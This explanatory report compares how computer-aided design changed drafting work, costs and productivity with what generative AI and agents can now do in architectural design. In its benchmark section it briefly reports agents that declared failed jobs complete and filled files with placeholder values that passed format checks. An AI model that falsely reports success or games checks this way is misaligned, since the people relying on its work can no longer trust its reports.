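# What the adoption of computer-aided design suggests about AI's effect on professional skill and authorship

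## What was CAD, and how were designs drawn before it?

Computer-aided design (CAD) is software for drawing or modelling objects on a screen, such as a gear, a circuit board or a hospital. It replaced the drawing board in engineering and architecture between the late 1970s and the 2000s. Writers sometimes use the name for engineering calculation software too, but this report calls that analysis software and keeps "CAD" for drafting and modelling, because the two changed working life in different ways. CAD has been affecting jobs, skill and authorship for decades, and many of these effects are documented. This makes it a tempting comparison for generative AI, meaning models that are trained on large collections of data and produce text, images, code or geometry on request.

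### The drawing office

Before CAD, engineers and architects often gave their sketches to a drafter (in Britain, a draughtsman), who turned them into exact drawings for a workshop or builder to work from. According to *Employment Outlook For Technicians* (Rosen, 1953), written for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, drafters also calculated dimensions, weights and tensile strength, and looked up tolerances, gear ratios and bolt sizes in engineering handbooks. Beginners traced or copied other people's drawings, which took little skill, and could rise to detailer, junior drafter, senior drafter and chief.

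Each grade did a different job. Senior drafters laid out the whole machine or building, detailers drew each part with its dimensions and materials, and checkers went over the sheets for errors. The careers guide Vault still describes the trade this way.

Making a permanent drawing often meant drawing it twice. Shapr3D's *Brief Overview of the History of CAD*, a chapter by the engineer David Weisberg, describes how the drafter drew in pencil with a T-square, triangles and compasses, taped tracing cloth over the drawing, and traced every line in ink, taking particular care with the lettering. Drawings were then checked, most heavily where a mistake could be disastrous. Aircraft makers had a harder job than most because they needed full-size drawings of large components to make accurate templates.

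To revise a drawing, the drafter rubbed out the old lines and drew new ones, or started a fresh sheet if the change was too large or repeated erasing had worn through the paper. The drawings weren't linked, so if an engineer made a bracket longer, somebody had to find each sheet that showed it and correct it by hand. A checker then had to look at all those sheets again.

Offices found ways to speed this up without computers. Drafting machines combined the T-square, scale and protractor in one device, which improved accuracy and saved a great deal of time, according to Machine Design's *Engineering Design Tools*. After the Second World War, suppliers sold stickers for recurring details. Drawing the components of one new machine could still take dozens of people weeks, according to a recollection in Gear Technology.

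### Programs that calculate

Engineers used computers before drafters did. In the 1950s, large defence and car firms began to buy or lease them for calculation. An engineer filled in a coding form, an operator punched the figures onto cards, and the computer ran the job when its turn came. The engineer got back a printed list of numbers, after a day for a minor problem and up to several weeks for a complex one.

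Finite element analysis best shows what these programs were for. It computes the stresses in a structure by dividing it into many small pieces. For each piece, a fairly simple equation relates the forces at its corners to how far those corners move. Neighbouring pieces share corners, so the equations join into one large system, which engineers write as *Ku = f*. Here *f* lists the loads, *u* the unknown movements, and *K* the stiffness of the whole structure. The computer solves for *u*, then uses the movements to calculate the stresses. A model with 1,000 corner points, each free to move in three directions, gives 3,000 equations to solve together, which is too many to solve with a slide rule.

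In Shapr3D's history, Weisberg recalls a homework problem from the late 1950s about a plain two-storey building. Solving it by hand took most of a weekend and taught him more arithmetic than structural design. He writes that a student with a laptop could take on a building ten times as large and try different beams and layouts.

Drafting software brings a different gain, because it saves hours on a drawing that a drafter could mostly have made by hand. Analysis software often produces an answer that the office would otherwise have gone without, so it mainly affects what gets built, and only indirectly how many people it takes to draw it. Kaplinski (1982), in *The Impact of Electronics on the International Economic Setting*, a study for the United Nations Industrial Development Organization, made a related distinction between industries that employ many people on design, where CAD saves labour,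 and products that depend on design so heavily that the labour saved hardly matters. Kaplinski thought that nobody could make advanced chips, nuclear power plants or civil aircraft without CAD, a term that in his study also covered analysis.

### From the light pen to the building model

The name "computer-aided design" dates from 1959, when researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) adopted it for work connected with computer-controlled milling machines. That year General Motors began a programme called DAC, for "Design Augmented by Computers", which Kaplinski treats as the first industrial application. The aircraft makers Lockheed and McDonnell followed soon after.

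Ivan Sutherland built Sketchpad at MIT around 1963. Users drew directly on a screen with a light pen. The demonstration caused a sensation, but Carpo (2023) points out in *A short but believable history of the digital turn in architecture* that the program could handle only elementary diagrams. Sutherland recommended it for highly repetitive or very accurate drawings, and thought pencil and paper were probably better for a drawing that only had to tell a workshop what to make.

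Commercial systems arrived with Applicon and Computervision, both founded in 1969. They sold "turnkey" systems, in which the supplier delivered computer, screens, plotter and software as one package. A typical one had a minicomputer with 8 or 16 kilobytes of memory and between one and four terminals. The software drew lines, arcs and mirror images, stored them, and plotted them on demand, so a revision now meant editing a file and plotting the sheet again. The stored designs were still mostly flat drawings. Shapr3D's *Autodesk and AutoCAD* describes an Arizona steel fabricator that used its $250,000 Computervision system strictly for two-dimensional drafting, even though the system could work in three dimensions.

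Mike Riddle, an employee of that firm, became convinced that a microcomputer could do the same job. He wrote a drawing program that became AutoCAD, which the new company Autodesk released for personal computers in 1982. AutoCAD did rather less than the turnkey systems and automated nothing new. Wohlers Associates recalls people saying that it offered 60 percent of conventional CAD's capabilities at a tenth of the price.

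Meanwhile, CAD was moving from drawings to three-dimensional models. The first three-dimensional systems stored a wireframe, which consists of points and the lines that join them. A wireframe doesn't record where the material is, so the software could not shade the object or hide its back edges without help. Solid modelling stores the enclosed volume, so a program can calculate the object's mass or a path for a cutting tool. Groups in at least eight places started work on it independently in the late 1960s and early 1970s. A Cambridge company, Shape Data, released the first commercial solid-modelling component in 1978, but Shapr3D dates the technique's real commercial arrival to the late 1980s.

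Parametric modelling stores dimensions and relations as rules, so that changing one value updates the whole shape. Parametric Technology Corporation brought it to a wide market in late 1987 with Pro/ENGINEER. If a designer sets a hole midway along a plate and then lengthens the plate, the hole moves to the new midpoint, and drawings taken from the model can change with it. Earlier CAD had only made such revisions less tedious. Parametric modelling also made drawings a by-product of designing rather than a separate job.

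Building information modelling (BIM) applies the same idea to construction. It is a shared 3D model of a building that holds data about its parts and is used to produce drawings. A door that may be two lines and an arc on a CAD plan is an object in a BIM model that can carry data such as its width, fire rating and manufacturer. Such tools go back to the 1980s, but Carpo places BIM's rise in the 2000s. He notes that builders and some governments embraced it, while architects with artistic ambitions often reviled it.

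### What it cost

Kaplinski estimated that a traditional drawing office needed about $2,000 of equipment per drafter. The prices below are not adjusted for inflation.

| Date | What the buyer got | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | IBM's first system with graphics | $3 million | Kaplinski |
| 1972 | Turnkey system with one station | about $150,000, and perhaps $50,000 for each further station | Shapr3D |
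| About 1980 | One terminal on a minicomputer system | about $70,000 | Kaplinski |
| About 1980 | One "seat" of CAD | about $125,000 | Shapr3D |
| Early to mid-1980s | Engineering workstation with CAD | about $75,000, then under $50,000 | Shapr3D |
| 1985 | Texas Instruments personal computer with AutoCAD | $10,000 | Shapr3D |

The two figures for 1980 probably differ so much because several terminals shared one system. Kaplinski gives $347,000 as the average price of a Computervision system that year, which is about $69,000 per terminal if five shared it and about $116,000 if three did. Either way, a firm spent at least thirty times as much per terminal as it did to equip a drafter who worked by hand.

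The price was high partly because suppliers recovered the cost of writing software by marking up the hardware. One customer found a disk drive listed at $75,000 that the original manufacturer sold for $8,000. Standard personal computers made such markups very hard to sustain. Even specialised drafting stations became cheap by the old standards. Shapr3D's *Miscellaneous companies* records one from Adra Systems at $15,750, later cut to $11,750.

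Whether a system paid for itself depended on wages as well as its price. Kaplinski considered a basic drafting system that cost $50,000, including its share of a plotter and floor space. Bought with a three-year loan at 15 percent, it cost roughly $22,000 a year. If one drafter with the system did the work of three without it, the firm saved the cost of two drafters, so the system paid for itself wherever a drafter cost more than about $11,000 a year, including overheads. If two shifts shared the terminal, the threshold fell to $5,500. The result depends heavily on the assumed threefold gain in speed, but it shows why suppliers expected a rush of buyers once cheap systems appeared.

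### Slow adoption, and slowest in architecture

CAD spread slowly at first. Kaplinski cites, with some caution, an estimate that it had reached less than 5 percent of American industry in 1980, two decades after General Motors began its programme. The older suppliers took 17 years to sell their first 100,000 seats, which they had done by 1987, while vendors of software for personal computers sold as many in five years. Personal computers became the main platform for most CAD users only in the decade after the mid-1990s, once they could match the performance of workstations.

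Electronics firms adopted CAD first because their chips and circuit boards were getting too complicated to lay out by hand. Aerospace and car companies adopted it because they had the money for mainframes and their curved metal surfaces were slow and costly to define on paper. Its use in mechanical engineering in general grew rapidly from about 1978. In the early 1980s, architects and civil engineers still used CAD only for maps and pipework, but suppliers expected these fields to become the main area of growth later in the decade.

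Small architectural practices could rarely justify buying CAD at first, because Kaplinski reckoned that a minicomputer system was unlikely to pay for itself with fewer than ten designers using it. One exception was a small American firm that received a large order for drawings of cabin walls in 1977. It bought a microcomputer and had drafting software written for it, which an equipment supplier then marketed. For most small offices, CAD became possible only with the personal computer, a change that the Computer History Museum's *Computer-Aided Design* also stresses.

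Carpo gives two more reasons. Pictures make large files, and in the 1960s and 1970s architects could not afford computers that could handle them. Architects had also seen a more ambitious idea fail. In the late 1960s, Nicholas Negroponte wrote a program at MIT that was meant to replace the architect. It held a stock of architectural rules and led the building's future user through a menu of choices. It never worked, and Negroponte published examples of its failures in 1970. When designers took up computers in the early 1990s, Carpo writes, they used them "as machines to make drawings, not as machines to solve problems". His date probably fits the experimental architects he writes about better than it fits ordinary offices, since Autodesk was already selling an AutoCAD extension with architectural units by 1985.

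Carpo also makes the comparison with today's AI, drawing on design history. He traces current systems to the learning machines of the late 1950s, an approach that lost out for decades to rule-based programs like Negroponte's. CAD and AI can be compared by their effects on the hours a job takes, the structure of firms, errors in drawings, credit and liability for designs, and the employment, skill and training of drafters, architects and engineers. The parallel is closest where generative AI speeds up drawing and documentation. It is much looser where people use AI to decide what to build, which is what Negroponte had in mind.

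## What does generative AI do in design work that CAD does not?

CAD entered design work near the end, when the drawings are made. Generative AI is so far most useful for the text and pictures that come before the drawings, and it is still unreliable at making the drawings. For example, suppose a clinic asks an architect for a small extension with four consulting rooms and an accessible toilet.

### One clinic extension, step by step

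*Architectural practice process and artificial intelligence* (El Moussaoui, 2025) sets out the usual stages of such a job, from the first client meeting to the construction documents and beyond. Most of the uses of AI in the table come from *Building an AI-ready architecture firm*, a toolkit from the American Institute of Architects (AIA). Some of these uses need an AI agent, a generative AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by using software itself.

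| Step | What CAD changed | What generative AI or an agent can attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | Almost nothing | Summarise the meeting with the clinic and draft a list of rooms |
| Site and zoning | Site plans became easier to draw and revise | Look up the rules for the address, draw the required distances from the boundary and write a summary |
| Concept | Little at first, then 3D models to look at | Make realistic pictures from a sentence or a sketch |
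| Layout | Rooms became easier to draw, copy and move | Propose the arrangement of rooms |
| Code checks | Distances became easier to measure | Answer questions about the code, or write a program that checks a BIM model |
| Specifications and correspondence | Almost nothing | Draft specification sections, emails and answers to the builder's questions |
| Construction drawings | Drawing, revising and plotting | Operate the CAD or BIM software and look for conflicts between sheets |

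El Moussaoui writes that CAD made construction documents quicker to prepare without changing the process around them. AI can attempt the step in every row, but the result may not be good enough to build from. AIA therefore sorts the uses by how much checking they need. Any member of staff can approve a draft email or an early concept image after a quick look. A summary of the zoning rules needs checking against a trusted source. For accessibility, life safety and anything an architect will stamp, AIA allows AI only for exploration, and a licensed architect must verify the final work independently.

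### Reading drawings, planning rooms and checking codes

Current models read the text on a drawing much better than they interpret the drawing itself. *AECV-Bench* (2026) tests models on 120 floor plans and 192 questions about drawings. Accuracy reached 95 percent on questions about text but was often between 40 and 55 percent when the models had to count doors or windows.

*AEC-Bench* (Mankodiya, Gallik et al., 2026) found a similar gap in real drawing sets from public projects, in which experts had planted mistakes. Agents scored nearly perfectly on the few wrong labels they could catch by reading the text alone. Most of the wrong labels required following a line from the label to the object it points at, and on those the average score was 5 percent. In 77 percent of all runs, the agents converted the drawings to plain text, which loses the position of everything on the sheet.

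The agents were good at finding the right sheet. With extra software for parsing drawings, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 found it in all 12 tasks, though three of the four authors work for the company that makes that software. The agents scored lowest on reviewing submittals, the product data and detailed drawings that a contractor sends in for approval. The best score there was 23.1 out of 100, largely because agents reported problems that didn't exist.

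Models do better at recognising a building. *ARCH-B* (Parikh and García del Castillo y López, 2026) tested 25 models on which plans, sections and photographs belonged together. The best model answered 83.9 percent of the questions correctly, although models were weaker at matching a floor plan to a photograph. People without expertise scored 35.35 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The study did not test architects, who would presumably do much better than non-experts.

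A small specialised model can now beat large general ones at generating layouts. *FLOORA* (Rezaei-Shoshtari, Wozniczka and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained at Autodesk's research group to fill the outline of an apartment block with flats, corridors and stair cores. The model first learned from millions of synthetic layouts. Architects then rated, ranked and corrected its proposals, and the team trained it further on 10,000 corrected layouts and 90,000 preferences, along with automatic checks that spaces did not overlap or leave gaps. Judges chose FLOORA over the general models in 89.3 percent of human evaluations. This result doesn't show whether an architect would have drawn a better plan. The layouts are only conceptual, since every corner sits on a 10-centimetre grid, which is too coarse to determine door clearances.

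A generated plan can also meet the request and still have oddly shaped rooms. Shao (2026), in *Where Generated Floor Plans Stop*, points out that researchers mainly score generated plans on whether the right rooms adjoin, which ignores the rooms' shape. Shao, who works at the architecture firm Skidmore, Owings & Merrill, set a limit on how narrow each type of room could be, chosen so that 5 percent of real apartments would fail. Of the plans from House-GAN++, a generator from 2021, 33.7 percent failed. Newer generators may do better. The model building codes contain no such limit, so an ordinary code check would miss the problem.

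Building-code checking itself looks more promising, because AI can write a program to do it. In *ARCHER*, Anand, Tan and colleagues (2026), at a Singapore government agency, had an expert write out a building rule in plain steps and mark which parts of a BIM model met it. One AI agent planned the checking program, another wrote it, and a third ran it on the marked model and reported the mistakes. The agents repeated this up to 30 times. The team then tested the program on a second model that the agents had not seen.

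DeepSeek-v4-flash is a cheap model that a firm can run on its own servers. Over ten rules, the programs it wrote matched the expert about 95 percent of the time and cost about $1.20 per rule. These scores count the best version from each run, so they are probably too high. An expert would still have to interpret each of Singapore's thousands of rules.

### Operating CAD and BIM software

An agent can use design software by looking at screenshots and clicking, as a person would, or by sending commands and scripts. *A Modular Reference Architecture for MCP-Servers Enabling Agentic BIM Interaction* (2026) describes the second method as the common one in BIM research, where a language model plans the work and calls the software's own functions, with light checking along the way.

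*EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 306 tasks in professional engineering programs, which they operated either by clicking or by sending commands. On most tasks, an agent got credit only if a checking program reopened the finished file and confirmed that it met every requirement. The best of seven models, Claude Opus 5, scored 44.7 out of 100 overall, 45.1 on CAD and 35.8 on building information modeling (BIM). Every model did worse by clicking than by sending commands.

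The agents did especially badly when a job passed through several programs, succeeding in only 6 of 168 runs. When Gao and colleagues let the agents choose their own software and steps for four of these jobs, 13 of 28 runs succeeded, where none had before. So the agents could often produce the design, but failed when moving it from one program to the next. This is a limitation for the clinic, whose architect, structural engineer and builder may all use different software.

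*CADWorld* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents, most of them older, on 200 tasks in FreeCAD, a free CAD program. The agents could use only the screen. The best completed 17.5 percent of the tasks, against 87 percent for one human expert, and no agent completed either of the two technical drawing tasks. On a sample of 50 tasks, the team let agents use scripts instead. Many of the files had the wrong internal structure, so an engineer could not go back and edit the earlier steps, which is much of the benefit of parametric modelling.

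BIM models are harder to edit than drawings because their parts depend on each other. For example, moving a window also means moving the opening in the wall. *BIM-Edit* (Nithyanantham, Kujat and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI models on 324 such changes and scored shape, labelling and connections separately. The best average score was 49.5 percent, and no model got more than 3.4 percent of the changes entirely right. *BIBIMBAP* (Kujat, Nithyanantham and colleagues, 2026), by much the same team, reported a best score of 50.2 percent on a separate set of 100 tasks.

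Agents come closer to professionals in engineering analysis. Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Buildrix*, compared them with engineers on eight tasks, such as predicting when people will occupy a building, none of which involved drafting. Agents averaged 78 out of 100 and engineers 84, but the comparison is rough because the engineers had supplied the tasks and some of the pass marks were close to the engineers' own results.

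The wording of the request mattered far more than the choice of model. Agents scored an average of 27 on the engineers' original requests, and 75 after an AI reviewer had questioned the engineers until the goals, inputs and outputs were clear. The questioning took a median of 65 minutes of the engineer's time.

Many of the failures would be easy to miss. In Gao and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol declared the job complete at the end of 87 percent of its failed runs. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, some agents that could not reach a weather service filled the files with placeholder values, which passed the format checks.

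### Six differences from CAD

Task scope is the share of a job's working hours that a tool can take over or speed up. CAD's task scope was large for a drafter but small for an architect who spent the day meeting the clinic's managers and writing specifications. Generative AI can attempt part of each of these tasks. How many hours it saves depends on how much checking the output needs, and the test results suggest that drawings need a lot. El Moussaoui cites a 2023 Goldman Sachs estimate that 37 percent of employment in architecture and engineering was exposed to automation by AI, but exposure means only that AI might be able to do the work.

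The two tools also differ in who comes up with the content. CAD software can copy a consulting room four times or keep a door centred in its wall, but a person chooses the room and the door. With generative AI, the user may supply one sentence and get everything else from the model. Sometimes the model's contribution improves on the user's own idea. In one of Jiang and colleagues' jobs, most agents that received the engineer's method followed it and matched the engineer's score of 94.4. In 11 runs, agents looked at the errors at each outdoor temperature, found a cold-weather operating mode that the engineer had missed, and scored at least 99.5.

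A third difference is repeatability. The same CAD command on the same drawing gives the same result. Generative models' output is usually partly random, so the same request can give a different building. In Autodesk's *In the Age of AI, Expertise is More Valuable than Ever* (2026), Vladimir Koylazov, chief technology officer of the visualisation company Chaos, says that AI still tends to "change things from one version to another". If the clinic asks for a larger window, the new picture may also have a different roof. Anand and colleagues avoid this by using AI to write the checking program, which then gives the same result every time it checks the same design model.

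It is also harder to see why AI produced a particular output. A CAD user can usually trace a shape back to the commands or dimensions that produced it. Any explanation a language model gives may be wrong even when its output is right. Kujat and colleagues found correct BIM outputs that rested on flawed reasoning, which might well fail on the next building. The AIA says architects must understand what AI did, "not just that it worked". Conventional software can be opaque too, and Anand and colleagues complain that the makers of many code checkers keep their code secret.

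Generative AI is much cheaper to start using than CAD was in 1980, when a terminal cost $70,000. In Gao and colleagues' tests, the average cost per task ranged from $0.44 to $18.78, and the best model was the most expensive. Its cost divided by its score is roughly $42 per task done correctly, not including the cost of checking which tasks were correct. A firm still needs its CAD or BIM software. But a client, such as a clinic planning an extension, can now make a picture of the building with a chatbot, something it would not have bought a CAD terminal to do.

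The last difference is that AI models improve within months, whereas CAD took decades to reach most offices. Jiang and colleagues cite Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions in more than 100 subjects, on which the leading models' scores rose from below 10 percent in early 2025 to above 60 percent by November 2026.

Progress on drawings is less even. Mankodiya and colleagues found that between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, scores rose from 61.0 to 84.3 for spotting broken cross-references but fell from 60.7 to 35.7 on technical questions about details. There were only 14 of those technical questions, with one attempt at each, so the drop may be partly chance. Test results also go out of date quickly. Claude Opus 5 led Gao and colleagues' tests in October 2026, and by November Jiang and colleagues were testing Opus 5.5.

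### When clients make the pictures

Schneider, Kilic and Stockhammer (2024) argued in *Empowering Clients* that image generators would let clients visualise their own ideas and leave architects to judge whether the results could be built. In their study, three architects, with between three and a half and eight years of experience, and two students spent an hour designing a house or hotel with DALL-E 3, an image generator available in ChatGPT, and then gave interviews. No clients took part, so the study is evidence only of what the participants expected from clients.

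Two of the five expected clients to design at home and then come to an architect to have the design checked. One feared that architects would just turn clients' pictures into plans. All five thought that public respect for the profession would fall.

They also found the tool hard to steer. When one participant asked DALL-E 3 to connect a barn structurally to a house, it only closed a door. Another complained that the tool ignored where the sun rises, which matters for placing windows. It was better at critiquing designs and gave useful comments on floor plans it could not have drawn, though it tended to treat unusual ideas as mistakes.

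At the time, all five agreed that AI was of little use after the first ideas because it could not produce floor plans or 3D models. That is now out of date, since FLOORA produces labelled layouts and agents can build and edit 3D models, though unreliably. Image tools have also become easier to fit into an architect's process. For example, Chaos sells one that makes the people and plants in a rendering more realistic without changing the building.

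But the complaint about precision still applies. Koylazov says that once a real project starts, an architect has to show exactly what the builder will build, and Chaos has no plans to let customers generate final designs.

### How widely designers use it

According to Autodesk, 90 percent of the workforce uses AI at Sweco, Europe's largest engineering firm, which has 23,000 experts and its own chatbot for searching project documents. Sweco supplied the figure, and Autodesk, a software vendor, published it on its website without explaining how Sweco counted. The figure also doesn't cover small practices. A survey of many firms with a stated sample would be much better evidence.

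Even if the figure is right, it counts the people who use AI, not the hours they spend on it. Sweco first hoped that staff would use the chatbot for emails, posts and summaries. Henri Veldhuis, its chief digital officer in the Netherlands, talks about the gains if everybody used AI for 10 or 15 minutes a day, which is 2 or 3 percent of an eight-hour day. By contrast, few firms had early CAD, but a drafter with a terminal could spend a whole shift on it.

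### Is AI only the next CAD?

El Moussaoui argues that AI, like CAD, is another tool, one that will take over repetitive work and leave the judgement to people. With CAD, architects worked faster and could explore more designs, but a project still went through the same stages. CAD did not replace architects, as many people in the 1980s had feared it would.

AIA notes that design and code-checking software increasingly has AI built in, with no separate mode, so many architects will get it through programs they already use. At Sweco, people review AI output before it goes to clients, and Veldhuis calls the automatic design of buildings a "fantasy".

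But El Moussaoui also writes that small practices with CAD could compete with much larger ones, and that some large companies shrank drastically or closed. So even if AI is the next CAD, it could still be very disruptive.

The architect and theorist Neil Leach takes the opposite view in AIA's *Is AI a tool or a taskmaster?*, a magazine article from October 2023. He thought AI was "going to radically change everything" and expected that within a few years a single platform could take a project from data to fabrication. Three years later, Gao and colleagues' agents could rarely carry a design through several programs, so his forecast of a single platform looks early at best.

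A better argument against the comparison is that we can learn little from CAD's history about a model that proposes the layout or a client who arrives with a finished picture. Philip Bernstein, an architect and Yale professor, suggests in the same article that some of that history may still apply, because firms will again have to choose whether to use the time they save to improve designs or to lower fees.

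For now, "the next CAD" fairly describes how a firm like Sweco uses AI, since people still check the output and decide what to build. But they do so partly because AI makes too many mistakes to be used unsupervised, and AI could improve much faster than CAD did.

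## How much faster did CAD make design work?

In the early 1980s, firms that used CAD usually estimated that it made drawing about three times as fast. The figure comes mainly from Kaplinski's study, which drew on interviews with 24 user firms, most of them in Britain, and 13 CAD suppliers. Kaplinski used a checklist rather than a questionnaire for the interviews. The user firms came from the suppliers' customer lists, and Kaplinski deliberately included some where CAD had gone very well and some where it had gone badly.

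Several of these firms had calculated a productivity ratio, the hours a job takes by hand divided by the hours it takes with the software. The table shows some of these ratios.

| Industry | Country | Main use of CAD | Average productivity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated circuits | US | Design | 2:1 after six months |
| Petroleum exploration | UK | Design | 2:1 |
| Car components | UK | Design | 3:1 after twelve months |
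| Public utility | US | Drafting | 3:1 |
| Aircraft | US | Design | 2.5:1 in 1979, 3.32:1 in 1980 |
| Architecture | UK | Design | 3.5:1 |
| Process plant | UK | Both | 4:1 |
| Electric motors | UK | Drafting | 6.6:1 |

The firms calculated these ratios themselves, and a firm that had just spent several hundred thousand dollars on CAD had some reason to report success. Kaplinski also cites a 1978 survey of 27 users, in which the ratios ranged from 2:1 to 27:1.

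The average of 3:1 covers both new drawings and changes to old ones, and CAD sped up the changes far more. Most users said that CAD was seldom faster than a pencil for a first drawing. The ratio for changes was often more than 20:1, and one firm calculated 100:1. For example, one user had to resize a biscuit-making machine. Working out the new dimensions of every component by hand meant many hours of work, but the CAD system rescaled them almost instantly. Firms also saved time by storing standard parts, such as a conveyor belt, and copying them into the next design.

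These figures suggest that drawing offices spent most of their time on changes and repeats. Suppose CAD saved no time on first drawings but made changes and repeats 20 times as fast. An office would then reach 3:1 overall only if changes and repeats had taken about 70 of every 100 hours, since those 70 hours would shrink to 3.5 and the other 30 would not change. This is plausible, because one designer of process plants told Kaplinski that the firm revised certain drawings 8 to 12 times.

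CAD could speed up repetitive work by much more than 3:1. The small American firm with the order for cabin walls cut its time per drawing from about 10 hours to 45 minutes within two months of getting its computer. A British firm close to bankruptcy had one year to launch a redesigned product that needed an estimated 12 person-years of drafting. Three designers with two terminals produced 8,000 drawings that year, when the average by hand was 400 per person a year. The speedup was about 4:1 based on the firm's estimate of the work, or nearly 7:1 based on the number of drawings.

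### Learning and reorganising

Kaplinski found that operators needed about three months with CAD to work as fast as they had by hand, and that most reached their top speed by the end of the first year.

Kaplinski gives a different curve for the drawing office as a whole. Output matched the manual system after one month and rose slowly until the fifth, when firms reorganised their work. It then rose quickly, reaching 3:1 by the tenth month. It's hard to see how an office could match its old output while its operators were still slower than before, so these dates are probably rough averages.

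The gains in drafting were similar from firm to firm, but gains elsewhere varied because they depended on managers changing how the rest of the business worked. Some firms fed their CAD designs straight into computer-controlled cutting machines. One sheet-metal firm used a program that packed shapes closely on each sheet, and its waste fell from 40 to 26 percent. IBM insisted that customers work out new procedures, such as how to release final drawings, before it installed a system.

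A firm might not get faster even when its individual designers did. In *Productivity Linkages in Computer-Aided Design*, Harris (1994) describes an aerospace company that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on CAD but had only 300 workstations for about 1,500 designers. The 250 heaviest users averaged 27.8 hours a week at a workstation and another 3.5 hours waiting for one. If they got nothing done while they waited, a productivity ratio of 3:1 would fall to about 2.7:1.

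These designers also estimated that becoming proficient took 9.4 months of training and practice, although a survey of 25 Canadian sites put the figure at 4.7. A ratio based only on designers' hours omits the programmers, trainers and maintenance staff the company also needed. Harris collected designers' opinions and working hours, not their output, so the study shows how designers spent their time but not how much faster the company became.

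### Did the time saved pay for the equipment?

Kaplinski's most detailed case is an American aerospace firm that compared CAD with hand drafting in 1980 and found CAD 3.32 times as fast. The firm used four terminals for two shifts a day, which came to 11,458 hours of CAD work a year. At that speed ratio, the same work would have taken about 38,000 hours by hand, so the firm saved roughly 26,600 hours a year.

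The terminals cost $126,757 a year and operating costs were $41,975, for a total of $168,732. (Kaplinski in one place calls the $41,975 salaries, but it comes to only $3.66 per terminal hour, too little to pay an aerospace drafter.) If an hour of drafting cost $10 including overheads, the firm saved about $266,000 a year, enough to cover the year's costs in under eight months. Kaplinski's own estimate of less than ten months holds if labour cost more than about $7.60 an hour. The firm would break even if each drafter cost roughly $11,600 a year, a little above Kaplinski's figure of $10,000.

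The terminals saved more than they cost to run only because they operated for two shifts. With one shift, they would have saved about $133,000 at $10 an hour, which is less than their running costs even if those had halved.

Kaplinski's figure for the workload is too high for a ratio of 3.32:1. It is 43 person-years of hand drafting, or about 78,000 hours, which is twice what these terminals could have replaced at that ratio. The firm may have had other terminals, or it may have calculated the ratio on a different set of drawings.

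### Drawing as if with a T-square

Many users never learned to get the most out of CAD. In the 1990s, Suresh Bhavnani and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University studied why CAD had raised productivity less than people expected. For *Understanding and Assisting CAD Users in the Real World* (1995), Bhavnani watched people at work in a federal architectural office. They had stopped learning and experimenting, and used the system inefficiently. *Mismatched metaphor* (1997) attributes the inefficiency to a "T-square metaphor", meaning that people approached CAD as they had the drawing board and so missed powerful commands that had no equivalent on paper.

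*The Strategic Use of Complex Computer Systems* (Bhavnani and John, 2000) describes an architect with more than two years' experience of CAD who had to remove the parts of lines that crossed 21 air vents in a drawing of ceiling panels. He cut the lines one at a time and then trimmed each to the edge of the vent, which took about half an hour and left at least one line in the wrong place. He could have drawn a box around each vent and deleted everything inside it in one step, using a command he already knew from other jobs.

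To estimate how much time one experienced CAD user could have saved with a better method, Bhavnani and John broke his method and the better one into small steps, such as pointing and clicking, and added up standard times for each step. The better method would have taken 71 percent less time. Nine other experienced users in the same office could have saved between 40 and 75 percent of the time they spent on their tasks.

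*From Sufficient to Efficient Usage* (Bhavnani and John, 1997) describes an earlier example, in which a user needed to draw two mirror-image L-shaped pieces of concrete. He mirrored the outline first and then had to fill both shapes with the dots and triangles that stand for concrete. Finishing the first shape before copying it, and using the command that fills a closed shape automatically, would have taken almost 40 percent less time.

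A 71 percent saving is a ratio of about 3.4:1. So on some tasks, experienced users were missing a gain as large as the one Kaplinski's firms got from switching to CAD. But these are calculations for short, repetitive tasks, not measurements of a whole day's work. Bhavnani and John also cite a real test, in which an experienced user redid a CAD job in 67.5 percent less time after a brief talk with an expert. Some of that gain probably came from doing the job a second time.

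CAD users kept their slow methods partly because nobody could see those methods in the finished drawing. Bad technique leaves smudges on paper, but a CAD drawing prints cleanly however long it took to make. Manuals did not help much, since only 2 of the 26 CAD books that Bhavnani and John examined went beyond describing commands.

Skill still seems to matter with newer software. In *What Sets Proficient and Expert Users Apart?*, nine proficient and ten expert designers had the same time to model the same object, and the experts completed more of it.

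### Why task scope can matter more than speed

Most design jobs include work that CAD does not speed up. Suppose a whole job takes one unit of time by hand. Let *s* be the task scope, and let *k* be how many times faster the tool makes that part of the job. The rest of the job still takes 1 − *s*, and the faster part now takes *s*/*k*. The speed-up of the whole job is therefore

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

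Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law. Some results for two values of *s* are:

| Speed-up on the tasks themselves (*k*) | Whole job when *s* = 0.3 | Whole job when *s* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.11 | 1.36 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 2.14 |
| 20 | 1.40 | 4.17 |
| Instant | 1.43 | 5.00 |

A tool that modestly speeds up most of a job can save as much time as one that instantly does a small part of it. If a tool covers 30 percent of the job, the whole job can go at most 1.43 times as fast, even if the tool is instant. A tool that covers 80 percent of the job gives the same overall speedup if it does that part 1.6 times as fast as working by hand.

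The value of 0.3 is only an illustration, but managers did tell Kaplinski that drafters spent only about 30 percent of their time drawing and much of the rest in discussion. The formula assumes that the other 70 percent stays the same, but Kaplinski's users reported that people at CAD terminals spent much more of the day working, so CAD probably saved more time than the formula suggests. Firms that calculated their ratios from whole person-years had already counted this effect, so for them 3:1 was the speed-up of the drafter's whole job.

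Generative AI can help architects with more of their tasks than CAD did, so it could save them more time even if it speeds up each task less.

Time spent checking and correcting AI's output reduces this gain. If that time is a share *c* of the original hours, the speed-up becomes 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k* + *c*). With *s* = 0.8 and *k* = 3, spending 20 percent of the original hours on checking and correcting cuts the speed-up from 2.14 to 1.5, and spending 53 percent eliminates the gain. Any measurement of AI's speed-up therefore needs to include this time.

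### How much time does AI save?

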